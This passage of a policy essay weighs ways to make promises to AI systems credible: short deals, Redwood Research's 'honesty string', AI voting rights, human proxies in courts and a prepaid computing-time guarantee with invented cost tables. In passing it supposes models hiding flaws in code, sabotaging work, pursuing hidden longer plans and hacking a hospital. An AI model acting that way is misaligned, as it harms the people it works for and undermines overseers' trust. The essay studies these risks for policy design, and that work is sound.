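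The office's survival is less impressive than it looks, because Labour led every Welsh government from 1999 until the May 2026 election. The new Plaid Cymru government has not yet had to choose between the office and something it badly wants. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, began challenging that government within weeks, though in *A Warning from the Future* (2026) he also welcomed its adoption of some of his recommendations. The office published its 2025–26 annual report in July 2026 and a formal review the same year.

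A commissioner for AI systems would have the same weaknesses, plus some doubt about what the systems want. The Welsh commissioner has called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales, so a guardian for future people and a guardian for AI systems could end up arguing over the same electricity. A government could also get rid of such an office by failing to appoint anyone, as Israel did, without having to repeal it.

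### Short deals

A deal that both sides complete within months does not need a later government to keep it. It gives governments less opportunity to break the promise, rather than more reason to keep it. At the 95% yearly survival rate used earlier, a promise has about a 99% chance of lasting three months and a 36% chance of lasting twenty years.

US redress for Japanese Americans shows why it helps to finish paying. In 1988 Congress promised $20,000 to each surviving person the government had interned during the Second World War. It did not provide the money at once, and some elderly survivors died before the first cheques went out in October 1990. Once a survivor had cashed the cheque, no later Congress had to renew the promise.

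A short deal works only if people can quickly check what they are getting. If a model shows them where it hid a flaw in some code, they can confirm it that day, but they can't do that with a promise not to sabotage anything for two years.

Credibility also conflicts with safety. Paying a model soon would make a promise more credible, but people may not want to give resources to a misaligned system until they are confident they could stop it from doing harm. Raemon, a commenter on Nardo's proposal, thought that even a payout in 2029 could go wrong in too many ways. Nardo agreed about large sums but was happy to give $100 to a malaria charity at a model's request, to set a precedent. Raemon could accept that, but was wary of a charity he didn't know, in case the donation was part of a longer plan by the model.

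The model must also believe the offer is real. Redwood Research suggests that a developer choose a piece of text, the "honesty string", and never lie to a model when that text is present. The developer would block outside users from typing it and let models learn about the policy during training. Cryptographic proof would be stronger in principle, but the proposal's author knows of no scheme that a language model could check without external tools, and a developer could tamper with those tools.

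A later government could do little to undo a completed deal except seize what the model had bought, but it could easily refuse to make new ones.

### Votes

A vote is the most direct answer to the credibility problem. It makes every promise to the voter riskier to break, including promises nobody has made yet, and it protects against drift as well as repeal. This is why the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model could calm a majority by extending the franchise but not by promising money.

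Unlike nineteenth-century workers, AI systems can be copied cheaply. If every copy could vote, a million and one copies of a system would outnumber the human voters in a country that had one million of them, and far fewer would be enough to decide a close election. Whoever controlled the copying would therefore control the result. If the developer could retrain the copies, it would in effect control their votes too.

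In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers giving AI systems rights in proportion to the chance that they deserve them. A system with a 15% chance of being a person would get 15% of a vote, but about 6.7 million copies could still outvote a million people. He prefers "patchy rights", under which a system might have full protection against theft and destruction but no right to reproduce or vote. He considers even this a poor compromise and would rather nobody created systems whose personhood is in doubt.

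Giving AI systems a fixed number of votes would remove the incentive to make copies to gain more. New Zealand has had separate parliamentary seats for Māori since 1867, and Parliament kept the number at four until the 1990s regardless of Māori population growth. An ordinary majority can still abolish these seats, although the rules for general seats have stronger protection. A small fixed bloc of votes for AI systems would be safer for people than one vote per copy, but it would affect outcomes only when the human parties were evenly divided.

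Giving AI systems only some rights leaves the original problem in place, since a system that can own property but not vote depends on other people's votes to keep its property. Full voting rights might not last either, because human voters would see that AI systems could be copied until they outnumbered them, and would have good reason to take the vote away while humans still had a majority.

### Would human courts and legislatures be fair?

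All of these arrangements rely on institutions that people run. In a comment on Nardo's proposal, Raphael Roche argued that an AI system would have good reason to doubt the impartiality of a legal system "created by and for humans". He added that courts are unpredictable even in disputes between people, which is why litigants pay for expensive lawyers. He still thought the proposal was better than nothing.

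Proxies are partly a reply to this objection. The judge would see the familiar case of a person suing a company over an unpaid contract, and Nardo thinks this could be more credible than giving the AI system rights of its own. The reply is weaker if everyone in the courtroom knows where the money will go.

Foreign investors have faced a similar problem, and many treaties let them take disputes to arbitrators instead of local courts. Typically each side appoints one arbitrator, and a third chairs the panel. After Spain cut its renewable energy subsidies, foreign investors won many of these cases. Spain has mostly refused to pay, and the European Commission has treated payment as illegal state aid. A foundation based abroad might be able to use the same kind of treaty, but the arbitrators would still be human and could not force a government to pay.

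Josh Snider, another commenter, would leave disputes to a future, hopefully aligned, superintelligence. A model might trust a superintelligence more than a court, but none exists yet, and the model would be relying on people to build one well and then obey it.

Courts may not need to be perfectly impartial. If a proxy has a 60% chance of winning a claim for 100, the claim is worth about 60 before legal costs, and the AI system can ask for a higher price to make up the difference. This argument works for courts, which at least try to be neutral. Legislatures are supposed to favour their voters, and no procedure makes them neutral towards a group that cannot vote. The better protection against a legislature is to leave it little to decide, by paying early or by making it liable for damages.

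### A guarantee of computing time

Suppose a state promises a retired model 1,000 hours of computing time a year for twenty years, to use as it likes under supervision. The values below are invented, like those in the earlier pension example.

Cancelling the guarantee saves the government money worth 4. It also wins public approval worth 6, because ministers can say they stopped giving computers to a chatbot while hospitals were short of money. The total gain from cancelling is therefore 10, even though the guarantee is cheap.

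The supported version uses a contract with human proxies, who would probably recover damages worth 3. It also gives university researchers one hour for each hour the model receives, which costs another 4. A dedicated fund pays for both, and a guardian publishes a record of the hours delivered. In the last column, the government rewrites the law to drop the model but keep the researchers.

| | Promise alone | Supported, government cancels everything | Supported, government drops only the model |
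|---|---|---|---|
| Lost votes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Organised opposition | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Public disapproval | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Procedural difficulty | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Damaged reputation | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total cost of breaking** | **6** | **16** | **9** |
| Saving from breaking | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Result | Government breaks the promise | Government keeps the promise | Government keeps the promise |

The supports are enough in ordinary times, but the margin in the last column is only 2. Suppose a different AI system hacks a hospital, and as a result applause for ending the guarantee rises by 3 and public disapproval of ending it falls by 1. The government would still lose more than it gains by cancelling everything (15 against 14). But it would now gain 10 and lose 8 by dropping only the model, so it does that, and the researchers have little reason to object.

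Paying in advance would help more than adding allies. If the state had given a foundation the money for all twenty years, the government would gain only applause, now worth 9, by cancelling. It would also have to seize private property, which might raise the cost by 3, to 11. The cost would then exceed the gain, so the model would keep its hours.

Prepayment is less expensive for computing time than for a pension. If the price of an hour fell by 30% a year, hours that cost 100 in the first year would cost about 4 in the tenth, and the total over twenty years would be about 333, instead of 2,000 at a constant price. The guarantee would be worth less to a model that wanted to keep up with newer systems, but it would keep its full value for one that only wanted to go on talking to people.

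The table covers open cancellation, but quieter breaches would be easier. A model that is not running cannot notice that it has missed its hours, so without the guardian's published record, perhaps nobody would notice. Officials would also rightly insist on a power to suspend the guarantee for safety reasons, since the model may be misaligned, but a government could use this power as a pretext for breaking the promise.

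The contract could require the state to make up suspended hours later and to get an independent reviewer to approve any long suspension. Both depend on the model still existing. Redwood Research recommends that developers save model weights, and ideally the records of what each copy was doing, so that people can work out what they owe, and pay it, once they are better able to judge. Storing a terabyte of weights costs a few hundred dollars a year at ordinary cloud prices, though guarding them against theft costs more. A state that missed years of payments could still make them up, unless it had deleted every copy of the weights.
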